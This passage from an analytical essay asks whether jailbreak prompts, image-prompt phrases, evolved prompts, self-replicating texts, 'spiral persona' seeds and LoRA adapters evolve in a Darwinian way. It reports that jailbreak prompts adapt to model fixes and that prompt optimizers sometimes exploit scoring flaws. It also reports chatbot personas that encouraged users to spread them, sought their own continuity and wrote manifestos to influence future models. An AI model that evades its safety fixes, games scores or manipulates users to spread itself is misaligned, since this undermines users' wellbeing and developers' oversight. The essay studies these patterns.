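People also share jailbreak prompts, meant to make a model drop its safety rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 of them from December 2022 to December 2023 and identified 131 groups of related prompts. Until August 2023, people shared them mainly on Reddit and Discord. From September, more than three-quarters came from websites that collect prompts. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 28 kept revising theirs for over 100 days. One highly effective prompt stayed online for more than 240 days.

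Developers' fixes put these prompts under a selection pressure that keeps changing. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Those that still worked should have had an advantage, since users can usually tell at once when a jailbreak fails. Jailbreak prompts are therefore the most likely of these groups to spread because of their own traits. Confirming this would require comparing each prompt's success rate with the number of copies people later made.

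### What happens when the host model changes

Developers keep replacing the models that prompts run on, and fixes are one example of this wider problem. In mid-2022, "artstation" was the fourth most common phrase in prompts for the image generator Midjourney. By late 2023 it had dropped out of the top ten. McCormack and colleagues explain that early versions of Stable Diffusion needed such phrases to produce good pictures and newer ones do not. But the users had changed too. The Midjourney sample grew from under 1,700 people to more than 34,000, many of them casual users who may never have learned the old phrases.

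"8k" and "4k" were still among the ten most common phrases in late 2023. Midjourney's developers then told users of the next version, V6, to leave them out as "junk", according to The Decoder's *midjourney v6 is now available for alpha testing*. *The Cultivated Practices of Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes people having to relearn how to write prompts every time a model changes.

A new model can also make new phrases useful. The Pony Diffusion XL models, released in January 2024, respond to a fixed system of tags such as "score_9". De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic found no such tags in earlier CivitAI prompts, but found them in 39.58% of prompts from February. This is strong evidence that the host model affects which phrases spread. It is weaker evidence about competition between the tags, because users adopted them as a set.

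A prompt can lose out to newer ones even if it still works. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. Some used the image model DALL-E 2 and others used its successor, DALL-E 3, which gave closer matches. Running the DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3 closed only 51% of the gap between the two groups. The rest of the gain from the new model came from people adapting their prompts to it. Having another AI model rewrite the prompts cancelled 58% of the gain. The old prompts worked better on the new model than on the old one, but selection depends on relative success, and prompts written for the new model did better still.

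Other researchers have moved prompts between different models after using software to tune them for one. The results vary a good deal:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tried this with 11 language models on a reasoning test. Prompts tuned for one model lowered the accuracy of the others by 1.4% on average.
- In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), a model gained 3.5 percentage points from a prompt made from its own reasoning and 1.3 points from one made from another model's.
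- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports that chess prompts helped in 31 of 49 transfers and did harm in 16.
- *ConceptMix++* (2025) found that prompts tuned for one image model usually improved the pictures of others as well.

On this evidence, a prompt usually loses part of its advantage when the model changes, and only sometimes all of it. How much this matters for evolution depends on how fast prompts change. Even at the current pace of model releases, a phrase used in image prompts can go through many rounds of copying before the model changes. But a prompt in a software project has about five recorded changes in all, so the model may be replaced before anyone has revised the prompt for it.

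### How Darwinian these prompts are

People copy stock phrases in image prompts word for word, so fidelity is very high, and turnover is fast. A single phrase has little room to vary, since "8k" can become "4k" but can hardly develop into anything complex, though combinations of phrases can vary almost without limit. Competition between phrases is probably intermediate. A user can add one without dropping another, but the version of Stable Diffusion behind DiffusionDB ignored everything after the first 75 tokens, and many prompts were longer than that. The phrases fit least well on whether their success depends on their intrinsic character, because guides and custom may have strongly affected what people copied. Overall, they are a clear but fairly simple Darwinian population, and they meet the conditions better than frontier models do.

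Prompts in software projects are closer to a marginal case. Programmers can vary them freely, but most new versions replace their parent, so few versions compete under selection. The same is true of a company's official system prompts. Anthropic published 12 successive prompts for its Sonnet models in under two years, and Patsakis and colleagues count an average of 1,319 words added or removed at each step. Recent official Claude prompts are about 3,000 words long, so fidelity between versions is only intermediate. Such a lineage has one successor at a time and few generations, much like the line of models it serves. Public copies like RooCode's are closer to the paradigm case, because the original stays in use beside them.

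## Prompts bred by evolutionary search

A prompt optimizer is a program that holds a population of prompts, scores them on test questions, has a language model rewrite the better ones and drops the rest. It keeps records that could show why a phrase spread, which nobody did for phrases such as "trending on artstation".

### One generation, step by step

Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customer emails into refunds, deliveries and other matters. The optimizer starts with four prompts and tries each on the same 20 emails. With prompts A, B, C and D, the model sorts 12, 9, 14 and 11 emails correctly, an average of 11.5.

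The program then pairs A with B and C with D. A beats B, so the program replaces B with a copy of A and asks a language model to rewrite the copy. C beats D, so the program replaces D with a rewritten copy of C. The rewritten copy of A has a new line, "Choose refunds if the customer wants money back, even for a late parcel", and gets 15 emails right. The rewritten copy of C has lost a useful definition and gets only 10 right.

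The population now scores 12, 15, 14 and 10, an average of 12.75. The Price equation splits the gain of 1.25 into two parts. Selection added 1.5, because the weaker prompt in each pair left no copies, and rewriting subtracted 0.25, because one rewrite scored three emails higher and the other four lower. In the next generation, the prompt that scored 15 will win any pairing, and its rewrite will start from text that already contains the new line.

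### Evolving the instructions for rewriting

In *Promptbreeder*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023) ran tournaments of this kind with 50 members, typically for 20 to 30 generations. They scored each member on 100 randomly chosen questions. A member usually had two task prompts, which the model used one after the other, and a mutation prompt with instructions for rewriting them. One mutation prompt was an instruction to restate the original without using any of its words.

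The mutation prompts evolved too. Sometimes the program asked the model to "summarize and improve" a mutation prompt, then used the new version on the same member's task prompts. A mutation prompt has no score of its own, so it survives only if the task prompts in the same member score well. A gene that raises the mutation rate can spread in a similar way, by being inherited along with the useful mutations it causes. When Fernando and colleagues removed the features that let the system change its own methods, results got worse in nearly every test.

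The program picked one of nine ways to produce each new prompt. One wrote a fresh hint from the task description alone, so some new prompts had no parent. Another, which the team called Lamarckian, worked backwards from a correct answer to an instruction that might have led to it.

The prompts ran on PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the best evolved prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION" and scored 83.9%. Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompting method, scored 60.5%, and OPRO, a rival optimizer, scored 80.2%. On hate speech classification, two long evolved prompts together scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-sentence instruction written by hand.

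EvoPrompt, another optimizer from the same year, keeps its rewriting instructions fixed. It starts from a set of hand-written prompts and produces offspring by combining two parent prompts or by changing the parts where they differ.

### Selection on random deletions

In Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt a language model writes the changes, so some of the improvement may come from the model writing good changes and not from selection. PromptQuine, from Wang, Hu and Bing's *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), avoids this problem by only deleting tokens at random. The search started with identical copies of a prompt containing one worked example. Each new copy lost between one and four tokens. The program scored each copy on a small sample of examples and drew the next parents from the copies that did best. At the end it ranked the survivors again on 200 examples.

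The surviving prompts often read like nonsense. In a pilot study that used a simpler search, deleting five words from a well-known prompt left "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The shortened prompt raised an older OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 81.5% to 86.7%.

The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on six text-classification tasks. The original prompt averaged 69.6%, EvoPrompt 73.6% and Promptbreeder 75.8%. PromptQuine deleted about half of the prompt and averaged 77.5%. When it started with four worked examples, it reached 81.3%.

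Wang and colleagues also compared evolution with random search, using each to generate 1,000 different pruned prompts. Random search seldom found a prompt better than those from a simple one-token-at-a-time search, while evolution found many more. This is good evidence that selection produced the improvement, because the deletions were made without regard to whether they would help.

Unusually, PromptQuine varies a prompt only by deleting tokens. A 100-token prompt has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, but a lineage can never gain a new word or regain a lost token. The results also depended on the starting text. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the final score ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on small changes to the original prompt's layout.

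### Learning from failures and keeping varied winners

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, gives the rewriting model much more information (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The program runs a prompt on a few training questions and collects the answers, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same few questions, the program scores it on a larger set and adds it to the pool.

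GEPA also chooses parents differently. It records which prompts did best on each question in the larger set. A prompt can be a parent if it is among the best on at least one question and no other prompt does at least as well on every question. Prompts that lead on more questions are more likely to be chosen. Each question works a little like a separate ecological niche. In the shop example, a prompt that sorted refunds perfectly but was poor at deliveries could still be a parent.

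The tests covered six tasks, including competition mathematics, questions that require information from several documents, and instruction following. The table gives average scores in per cent. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights by rewarding good answers. MIPROv2 and TextGrad are other prompt optimizers.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 45.2 | 53.0 |
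| GRPO | 48.9 | not tested |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| TextGrad | not tested | 59.1 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.4 | 66.4 |

GRPO beat GEPA on one of the six tasks, the AIME mathematics competition, by 38% to 32%. The last row adds a recombination step to GEPA that combines parts of two lineages with a shared ancestor. This step helped one model and hurt the other, and *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (2026) treats its timing as an open problem.

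It is less clear that GEPA needs its varied set of winners. On four tasks, Agrawal and colleagues found a gain of 12.4 percentage points with the varied set, compared with 6.1 when the program always rewrote the single best prompt. But *GEPA-Curator* (2026) reports little difference between the two methods and uses the simpler one.

### Whether improvements accumulate

An optimizer might find a good prompt in one lucky rewrite, so a good final prompt doesn't prove that improvements built on one another. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) used 1,750 runs on prompts and short programs to test whether they do. In half of the design, the model always rewrote the best version so far, while in the other half it rewrote the original each time. Runs in both halves returned the best version they had found, so the comparison isolates the effect of inheritance.

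Across seven tasks, rewriting the best version so far gave a final accuracy that averaged 23.8 percentage points higher than starting over each time. A second model showed a similar gain. Rewriting was still 15.7 points ahead when the model that started over got a summary of every failure and the model that rewrote saw only four failures per round.

In one task, the accumulation is visible in the prompts themselves. The task was to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories, whose exact names the model could learn only from feedback. Yang and Shi told the rewriting model to copy such facts into the prompt. With inheritance, the final prompts named 11.7 of the 12 categories on average and scored 85.6%. Without it, every final prompt named four, and the average score was 31.7%.

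Most of the tasks had rules that the starting text left out, which favours any method that can collect rules. On two tasks that the model could nearly solve already, inheritance made almost no difference. Inheritance may also not always be the best use of a budget. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* that, in searches for programs, the best balance between more generations and more fresh starts changed with the task, the method and the budget.

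Mistakes and clutter can accumulate as well. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a software agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after a first set of tasks and 195 after a second. It contained details specific to particular tasks in the first set and did worse on later tasks. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) cites a comparison in which optimizers made prompts up to 14.7 times as long and sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring.

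### The leading methods in 2026

GEPA became the usual baseline for prompt optimizers, and its developers have since extended it to other kinds of text, including code, in *optimize_anything* (2026). It remains strong among optimizers with a fixed procedure. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* compared six of these on eight models, and GEPA had the highest median gain. Another optimizer, SIMBA, produced the largest single gain, raising Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to 33.9% of puzzles solved. Four of the eight models did not improve significantly with any optimizer.

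The best results now come from letting a strong model run the whole search. Xue and Yang (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agents*, gave GPT-5.5 a set of written instructions to improve, a budget and a way to test changes, and let it decide what to try and when to stop. This approach beat GEPA in five of six comparisons and lost the sixth by 0.21 percentage points. The largest difference was on a mathematics benchmark, where its instructions scored 68.6% and GEPA's scored 40.3%. GEPA also used GPT-5.5 to rewrite instructions, so a stronger rewriting model doesn't explain the difference.

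Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*. Their agent beat GEPA on all four prompt tasks with the same number of calls to the model under test. The margin was under two points on three tasks and 11 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of software tasks.

Weaker models still need a fixed procedure. Xue and Yang found that with the mid-sized Qwen3.5-27B running the optimization, SkillOpt, an optimizer with set stages and small edits, did better than free search. An even smaller model could not run the free search.

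Evolutionary search can therefore improve a prompt, but it is no longer the best method when a frontier model is available. The agents keep some of its features. Li and colleagues describe an agent that moves through a tree of candidates and returns to an earlier branch when a later one fails. But more of the improvement probably comes from well-chosen rewrites and less from sorting good variants from bad. Whether such purposeful changes make the process less Darwinian is a separate question.

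Some hand-written prompts are also hard to beat. In *MAGE* (2026), a fixed prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning scored 70.0% on a mathematics task, more than any of the optimizers that learn from written feedback.

### The cost of a variant

Promptbreeder replaces half of its population of 50 in each generation, so a run of 20 to 30 generations tests 500 to 750 new variants. By comparison, five leading developers together released 44 major models between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026.

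The difference in price is even larger. The chess study's 141 optimization runs and baseline tests cost about $800, or less than $6 a run. Li and colleagues estimate that one of their runs costs under $20, roughly the same as a GEPA run. A $200 million training run costs as much as ten million optimization runs at $20 each.

A fairer comparison is with a small amount of retraining for the same task. In the GEPA experiments, GRPO trained only a LoRA adapter and used 24,000 rollouts (scored attempts at a question) for each task, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

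Prompt optimizers use most of their token budget for testing. Yang and Shi found that writing new prompts took only 2% to 15% of the tokens GEPA used. Because new variants take so little compute to write, the search is limited by the compute needed to find out which are better.

### Moving evolved prompts to other models

Developers often replace host models, so a lineage of prompts can last only if its improvements carry over to the new model. The prompts that GEPA evolved on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points without further changes. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by 12.2 points, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) also found that prompts evolved on Qwen3-8B mostly kept their advantage on models from two other families, though they were specific to their task. Image prompts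 in *PromptEvolver* (2026) still outperformed the baseline on two other image generators.

In other tests, prompts transferred less well between models. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), GEPA's prompts worked very well on DeepSeek-V3.2, the model they evolved on, but hand-written prompts beat them on Claude Sonnet 4.6. *APO-DD* (2026) reports that some prompts tuned for one model did worse on another than the untuned prompt did. In the chess study, the prompt with the largest gain on its own model made five of the seven other models perform worse.

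A heavily pruned prompt may fail on models other than the one it was pruned for. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut worked examples down to the shortest text that still worked for one model, then tested that text on five others. The text cut down for Gemma 2 9B had a mean accuracy of 96.7% on the other models, while the text for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five. Very short texts tended to do worst.

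These results fit a simple explanation, though nobody has tested it properly. Facts about a task, such as the names of the bank's categories, should help any model that can read them, but wording that exploits one model's habits stops helping when the model changes.

### Strong selection and short lineages

Bred prompts meet most of Godfrey-Smith's criteria well. The program copies a winning prompt exactly, and a rewritten version usually keeps most of what its parent had. On Yang and Shi's measure of retention from parent to child, scores across the seven tasks ranged from 0.70 to 1.00. Turnover is fast, and variation is plentiful except in a system like PromptQuine, which can only delete text. Success depends heavily on a prompt's own traits because all the prompts face the same kind of test. The stock phrases in image prompts fell short on this criterion.

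The fitness landscape is less favourable. Wang and colleagues repeated a greedy search, deleting tokens in a different order each time, and the runs ended with quite different scores, as happens when a landscape has many separate peaks. The lineages are also short, because a run lasts a few dozen generations at most, after which the user keeps one prompt and discards the rest.

Within a run, these prompts are closer to a paradigm case of Darwinian evolution than image phrases or frontier models are, because they carry heritable variation that selection can build on cumulatively. But an optimizer scores the prompts against a standard that a person chose, then copies some and discards others, whereas a cell copies a virus without first testing it. The optimizer is therefore breeding prompts, which doesn't show that they would evolve unaided. Showing that would require finding the same build-up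 of improvements in prompts that spread with nobody scoring them.

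## Text that causes its own copying

A chain letter contains a request to send it on, so its wording affects how many copies people make. If someone adds a threat of bad luck for breaking the chain, and the threat persuades more readers to send the letter on, the new version will outnumber the old one. Nobody has to score the letters or select the best ones, so texts like this could show whether prompts evolve without a breeder.

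A language model can help copy a text by responding to it with a near copy, or by encouraging its user to post the text where other people will try it.

### Models that answer their own output

In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues (2024) looked for texts that a model gives back unchanged. In their simplest set-up, the monologue, a model answers a text, then answers its own answer, and so on. They ran this loop 15 times on each of three small open models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), TinyDolphin (1.1 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They cut answers off at 1,000 tokens. They changed the random numbers used to choose words at every step, so a text could not return just because the model had repeated the same random choices.

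A text counted as self-replicating if it appeared at least four times, word for word and at regular intervals. Other texts could come in between, as when a model alternates between two replies. Qwen reached such a text after a median of 13 steps and TinyDolphin after a median of 21. Mistral took 191 steps on average.

The texts that lasted were mostly polite filler. TinyDolphin went from a string of random letters and numbers to "If you need anything else, please let me know. I'm here to help!" in six steps. Given the same string, Qwen kept producing requests for more details so that it could assist. Mistral started from the question "Will AI take over the world?" and about 120 steps later was still producing statements that ethical collaboration is essential to a good future with AI. The wording kept changing, for example from "essential" to "vital", but the meaning stayed the same.

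A model can reach a self-replicating text without any selection, because each text in a monologue has exactly one successor. In terms of the Price equation, all the change comes from transmission. Heredity is doubtful too, because if many different openings lead to the same offer of help, the final text reflects the model's training more than the opening it came from. Mistral's monologue is a better case of inheritance, since its later texts kept to the subject of the first.

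Other experiments with chains of models support this caution. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), each model rewrote a text and passed it to the next. The texts drifted towards particular levels of toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, more strongly for toxicity than for length. A text already at such a level can look stable even if the models are not copying it closely. In *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), a story passed through a chain of 50 model agents stayed the same for a while, changed in a burst, then stayed the same again, so a run of exact copies doesn't guarantee that the next one will be exact.

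Stenzel and colleagues also built a "soup" that held several texts at once, which made it closer to a real population. At each step, a randomly chosen model read one text alongside at least one other, and its answer replaced the first text. With five texts and the two smaller models, the soup settled on advice about a balanced lifestyle or offers of help. Successive versions differed by only about two characters, because TinyDolphin always put a space at the start and Qwen always put a line break at the end.

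A soup with all three models started from three passages of the Declaration of Human Rights in different languages. TinyDolphin always answered in English, so the soup soon lost its other languages. It ended up as a discussion of faulty web-page code. TinyDolphin produced a sentence about the code's "font-size" property, and two steps later Mistral replaced a different text with one that opened with the same words. The original text stayed in place alongside its copy, which never happens in a monologue. But a soup of three texts is too small to show much selection, and the team left the soup's evolutionary properties for later work. Larger models also took longer to converge, so today's frontier models may behave differently.

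### The error threshold

Copy and paste makes no errors, but a model that writes out a copy of a text generates every token again and can get any of them wrong.

Suppose a text has L tokens and the model miscopies each one with probability u. A copy is exact only if all L tokens are right, so the share of exact copies is

Q = (1 − u)^L.

Let the original text leave a copies in each round, and let every miscopied variant leave b. If the original makes up a share p of the population, its share in the next round is

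p′ = paQ / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is the replicator dynamics with one change: only a fraction Q of the original's copies still count as the original. When the original is rare, the bottom of the fraction is close to b, so its share grows only if aQ is greater than b. It can therefore persist only if

a / b > 1 / (1 − u)^L.

This limit is the error threshold. If a text has 500 tokens and one token in a thousand is copied wrongly, about 61% of copies are exact, so the original has to leave about 1.65 times as many copies as its variants to persist. It dies out if it leaves only 1.5 times as many. If it leaves twice as many, it levels off at about 21% of the population, and the rest are its altered descendants.

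| Length in tokens | Errors per token | Exact copies | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.001 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 500 | 0.001 | 61% | 1.65 |
| 2,000 | 0.001 | 14% | 7.4 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.7% | 152 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.001% | about 70,000 |

The last row roughly matches a loose paraphrase. No wording could spread 70,000 times better than its variants, so even a short paragraph can't survive word for word if models keep paraphrasing it.

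The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, that all variants leave the same number of copies, that no error reverses an earlier one, and that the population is large enough that chance doesn't matter. It also treats every changed token as a loss, which is the least realistic assumption for ordinary prose. If only 100 of the 500 tokens affect how often the text is copied, about 90% of copies keep all 100, and the advantage needed falls to 1.11. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that rephrases a sentence changes many tokens together.

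The error rate depends on how the copying is done. Some lineages in *Self-Replicating Language Models* copied themselves without error and stopped evolving. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) put texts through repeated rounds of translation and found that longer chains often distorted them more. Less random word choice and stricter instructions reduced the distortion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) report that ideas passed between connected AI agents tend to drift when agents retell them and to last when agents copy them exactly. They also report that there is no evidence of very successful spread in the wild.

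### Seeds, spores and spiral personas

The best-known candidate outside the laboratory is a group of chatbot characters that Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) calls spiral personas. They write at length about spirals, recursion, consciousness and the rights of AI systems. Their users often believed they had "awakened" a hidden being, and many published its writings.

Two kinds of text helped the personas spread. A seed is a short prompt, usually a paragraph or two, meant to bring out a persona of this general type in a new chat. A spore is a fuller record of one particular persona, which lets a user revive it later or move it to another company's model. People posted seeds for strangers to try but kept most spores for themselves, though some shared theirs widely. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they produced a persona of this type about half the time.

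Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and only a small number over the next few months. The number jumped at the start of April, mainly among people using GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models. Lopez thinks the most likely cause is a March 27 update to the model. ChatGPT's memory of past chats, added on April 10, and a release on April 28 that became notorious for flattering users both came after the jump.

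In May, users began introducing their personas on Reddit. By June many had started projects, such as writing seeds, founding forums or campaigning for AI rights, and by July some accounts were posting almost nothing but AI-written text. Activity fell in August, when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, though the company brought the model back a few days later. The timing varied considerably between cases.

Lopez gathered the cases by reading hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, without using AI tools in case a model distorted the record. The sample includes only people who posted in public. Lopez also treated certain features, such as alchemical symbols, as signs of a spiral persona, so personas with other imagery would have been easy to miss, and the cases may look more alike than they were. Few users had published transcripts, which makes it hard to know how many personas began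 with a seed. Lopez had no comparison group, so the listed risk factors, including psychedelics, heavy cannabis use and mental illness, are only impressions.

The essay gives no total, but Lopez has since counted about 10,000 cases in 2025 across Reddit, Discord, LinkedIn, Substack and X, according to *Le « spiralisme », cette croyance née autour des chatbots d'IA* (Loupia, 2026). The count shows little about how well each persona spread. *A Religion With No Church* (Brinsa, 2026), discussing reporting by The Verge, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement.

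### Copying or triggering

A commenter on Lopez's essay compared seeds to prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. A prion makes other proteins misfold, but it passes on very little information, because those proteins could already fold that way. Similarly, a model might have a latent tendency to produce spiral personas, and a seed might only trigger it.

There is some evidence for this. GPT-4o produced spiral personas for users who had not asked for them. Lopez also thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, partly because some users were upset to see other people posting what they had thought were their own insights. A pseudonymous essay, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), points out that models trained on much the same text could produce the same vocabulary without any copying between them. It proposes asking models from before the boom neutral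 questions about the gap between one chat and the next, to see whether the same words appear.

Running many different seeds on one model would test heredity more directly. If personas from the same seed resemble each other more than personas from other seeds, the seed is passing something on. Lopez does not report such a test. Spores would probably pass this test, since they describe a particular persona in detail. But a user who loads a spore is usually continuing an old persona rather than starting a second one, so most spores help a persona survive but not multiply.

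Even if personas inherit little, the seeds could still evolve. People paste them exactly, edit them and post the results, and a seed that works more often should attract more users. People would then be copying the seed for the persona it produces, much as they copied "trending on artstation" for the good pictures. Some of this is selective breeding, however, because the people who wrote seeds often tested them first.

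The spiral personas may also have mixed descent. Another reader of Lopez's essay sees older material in them, including Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and the debate over whether Google's LaMDA was sentient. This reader expects that if someone removed all trace of spirals, the parts would recombine in some other form.

Personas can also spread through training data. John David Pressman, who also commented on the essay, had described this route in November 2022. People post AI-written text online and developers train later models on it, so personas that prompt users to post their text could become more common. A persona that asked its users to delete every chat would leave nothing for the next model to learn from. According to Lopez, many of the personas' manifestos were openly written to influence future models. But each generation takes as long as training a new model,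 so this route lacks the fast turnover that gives small texts their advantage.

### What the parasite analogy predicts

Raymond Douglas's *Persona Parasitology* takes the comparison with parasites further and derives predictions from it. Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information that can exist in both models and people, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona can therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms the people who spread it.

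In biology, a parasite that needs long contact with its host does better if it keeps the host alive and active, while one that can survive outside the host can do more damage and still spread. By analogy, a persona that depends on a lasting private relationship with its user should be fairly mild, but one that only needs the user to upload a manifesto could be much more harmful.

Douglas expected the personas to divide within about a year into strains suited to different websites, audiences and ways of spreading. It would count against strong selection if the personas still looked much the same in late 2026, or if they routinely mixed several ways of spreading. There is little sign of separate strains so far. In August and September 2026, Loupia and Brinsa still described a single movement concerned with AI consciousness and AI rights, though they drew largely on cases from 2025. Lopez had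 already found that users' projects often combined seeds, forums and manifestos. The prediction seems to be failing these tests, although Douglas warned that strains would take longer to appear if few people were affected.

Another prediction was that personas would keep their useful behaviours (seeking continuity, campaigning for AI rights and forming close pairs with users) while other imagery replaced their decorative spirals and alchemical symbols. The nearest thing to such a change is Crustafarianism, whose pictures show lobsters and broken shells. *Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes it as a religion that AI agents seem to have created on Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. But nothing connects it by descent to the spiral personas, so it isn't evidence that their imagery changed.

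Douglas also predicted that if AI companies suppressed the personas, subtler ones would appear within months. Instead, according to a reader of the essay, large-scale new cases seem to have ended with GPT-4o. Withdrawing a model is a harsher measure than filtering, and a text that works on only one model can't survive its loss. But Lopez had found that most large models could keep a persona going once it had started, so a pattern that was good at spreading should have moved to them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people trying to save the model's character themselves, but they could have been preserving a companion without passing anything on to others.

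The last prediction was that mild harm would become more common, severe harm would continue, and fewer cases would fall in between. Douglas was least sure of this one, and none of these accounts measures harm well enough to test it.

The reader who noted the end of new cases has a simpler explanation, which is that training had taught GPT-4o to produce vaguely spiritual conversation because some users responded well to it. This explains the sudden start and the decline better than the parasite analogy does. If that is right, most of the selection acted on the model during training, and the seeds and spores played a minor part.

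### Belief as a means of copying

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, commenting on Lopez's essay, objects that the parasite analogy leaves out what the users think. Someone who believes that a text is a plea from a suffering mind has an ordinary reason to post it. If the belief is false, posting the text is misguided altruism rather than an infection. An account of spiral personas that treats their users as mere carriers would explain very little, just as an account of Christianity would if it described churches, hymns and converts but never mentioned what Christians believe.

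Another commenter replied that texts claiming to come from a conscious being will spread if the claim gets people to copy them, whether or not it is true. Nostalgebraist answered that users' psychology still matters, because nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing what makes people pass them on. Lopez added that willing hosts can still have parasites, since an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus might be delighted to spread it.

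Both sides can be right, because people can have their own reasons for spreading a text while selection acts on its wording. Bees visit flowers for nectar, and flowers still evolve to attract bees. Likewise, one seed could spread further than another because of people's beliefs and pleasures. A Darwinian account depends only on whether differences in wording lead to differences in copying. Whether the spread harms anyone is a separate issue, and "parasite" is a poor word for texts whose users are happy and well.

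The objection weakens any claim that these texts copy themselves. A seed depends on people as a virus depends on cells, but unlike cells, people can read it, judge it and decide to stop spreading it. If they spread a seed mainly because a friend recommended it or because they miss GPT-4o, its success depends less on its own wording, and selection has less to act on.

### How these texts score

| Criterion | Texts in a model loop | Seeds | Spores |
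|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Often low at first, then nearly perfect | Very high when pasted | High when pasted |
| Variation | Shrinks to almost nothing | High | High |
| Turnover | One model reply | Probably days to weeks | Slow, as most continue one persona |
| Success depends on its own traits | Weakly, because the model's habits dominate | Unknown | Unknown |

Texts in a loop are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution. They lose their variation as their copying becomes exact, and in a monologue there is no competition. Most spores are also marginal, because they rarely produce additional personas.

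Seeds have the most potential for Darwinian evolution. They are short enough to survive a few copying errors, people usually paste them rather than retype them, and anyone can change them. They are also far more numerous than frontier models and much quicker to revise. But there is no evidence that better-worded seeds left more copies, so for now they rank below both the stock phrases in image prompts, whose spread is well documented, and the prompts bred by optimizers. It may be possible to find some, since Reddit posts are public and dated. Lopez has been archiving spores, and a similar archive of seeds would let researchers count the copies of each version and test whether the versions that worked spread more.

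## LoRA adapters and merged models

The descent of LoRA adapters should be easier to study than that of prompts. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models, hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters and has a tag for naming the model that an upload was made from. Uploaders often use the tag, whereas hardly anyone who posts a prompt says where it came from.

### How an adapter works

Most of a language model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. At each step, the model multiplies a list of numbers, x, by a matrix W. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every number in W. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as a correction:

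h = Wx + BAx.

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. Together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as W. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096.

This saving limits what an adapter can do. The product BA is as large as W, but each of its 4,096 rows is a weighted sum of the same 8 rows of A. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but also makes the file larger.

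Kliukovkin (2026), in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?*, examined 7,051 public adapters in November 2026. Their median rank was 16, and three-quarters changed all seven main matrices in a layer. For a base model with 8 billion weights, the median adapter file was 160 MiB, about 1% of the model's size.

Adapters can also be cheap to train. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of 62 tasks, using 100 examples per task, and raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 65.7%. Reinforcement learning takes far more computing. In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), training one adapter this way for a model with 7 billion weights took 61 hours on eight data-centre chips, which would cost about $1,000 to $2,000 at $2 to $4 an hour per chip. At $2,000 each, 100,000 such adapters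 would cost as much as a $200 million training run.

### Further training, merging and stacking

A new adapter normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so at first it has no effect. Hugging Face records it as a child of its base model, but it has inherited nothing from any other adapter. If adapters are a separate population, with the base model as their host, the new adapter is a founder with no parents.

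When someone trains an existing adapter further, the new adapter inherits all of the original's weights. Training then changes some of them, so the new adapter can keep much of what the original learned.

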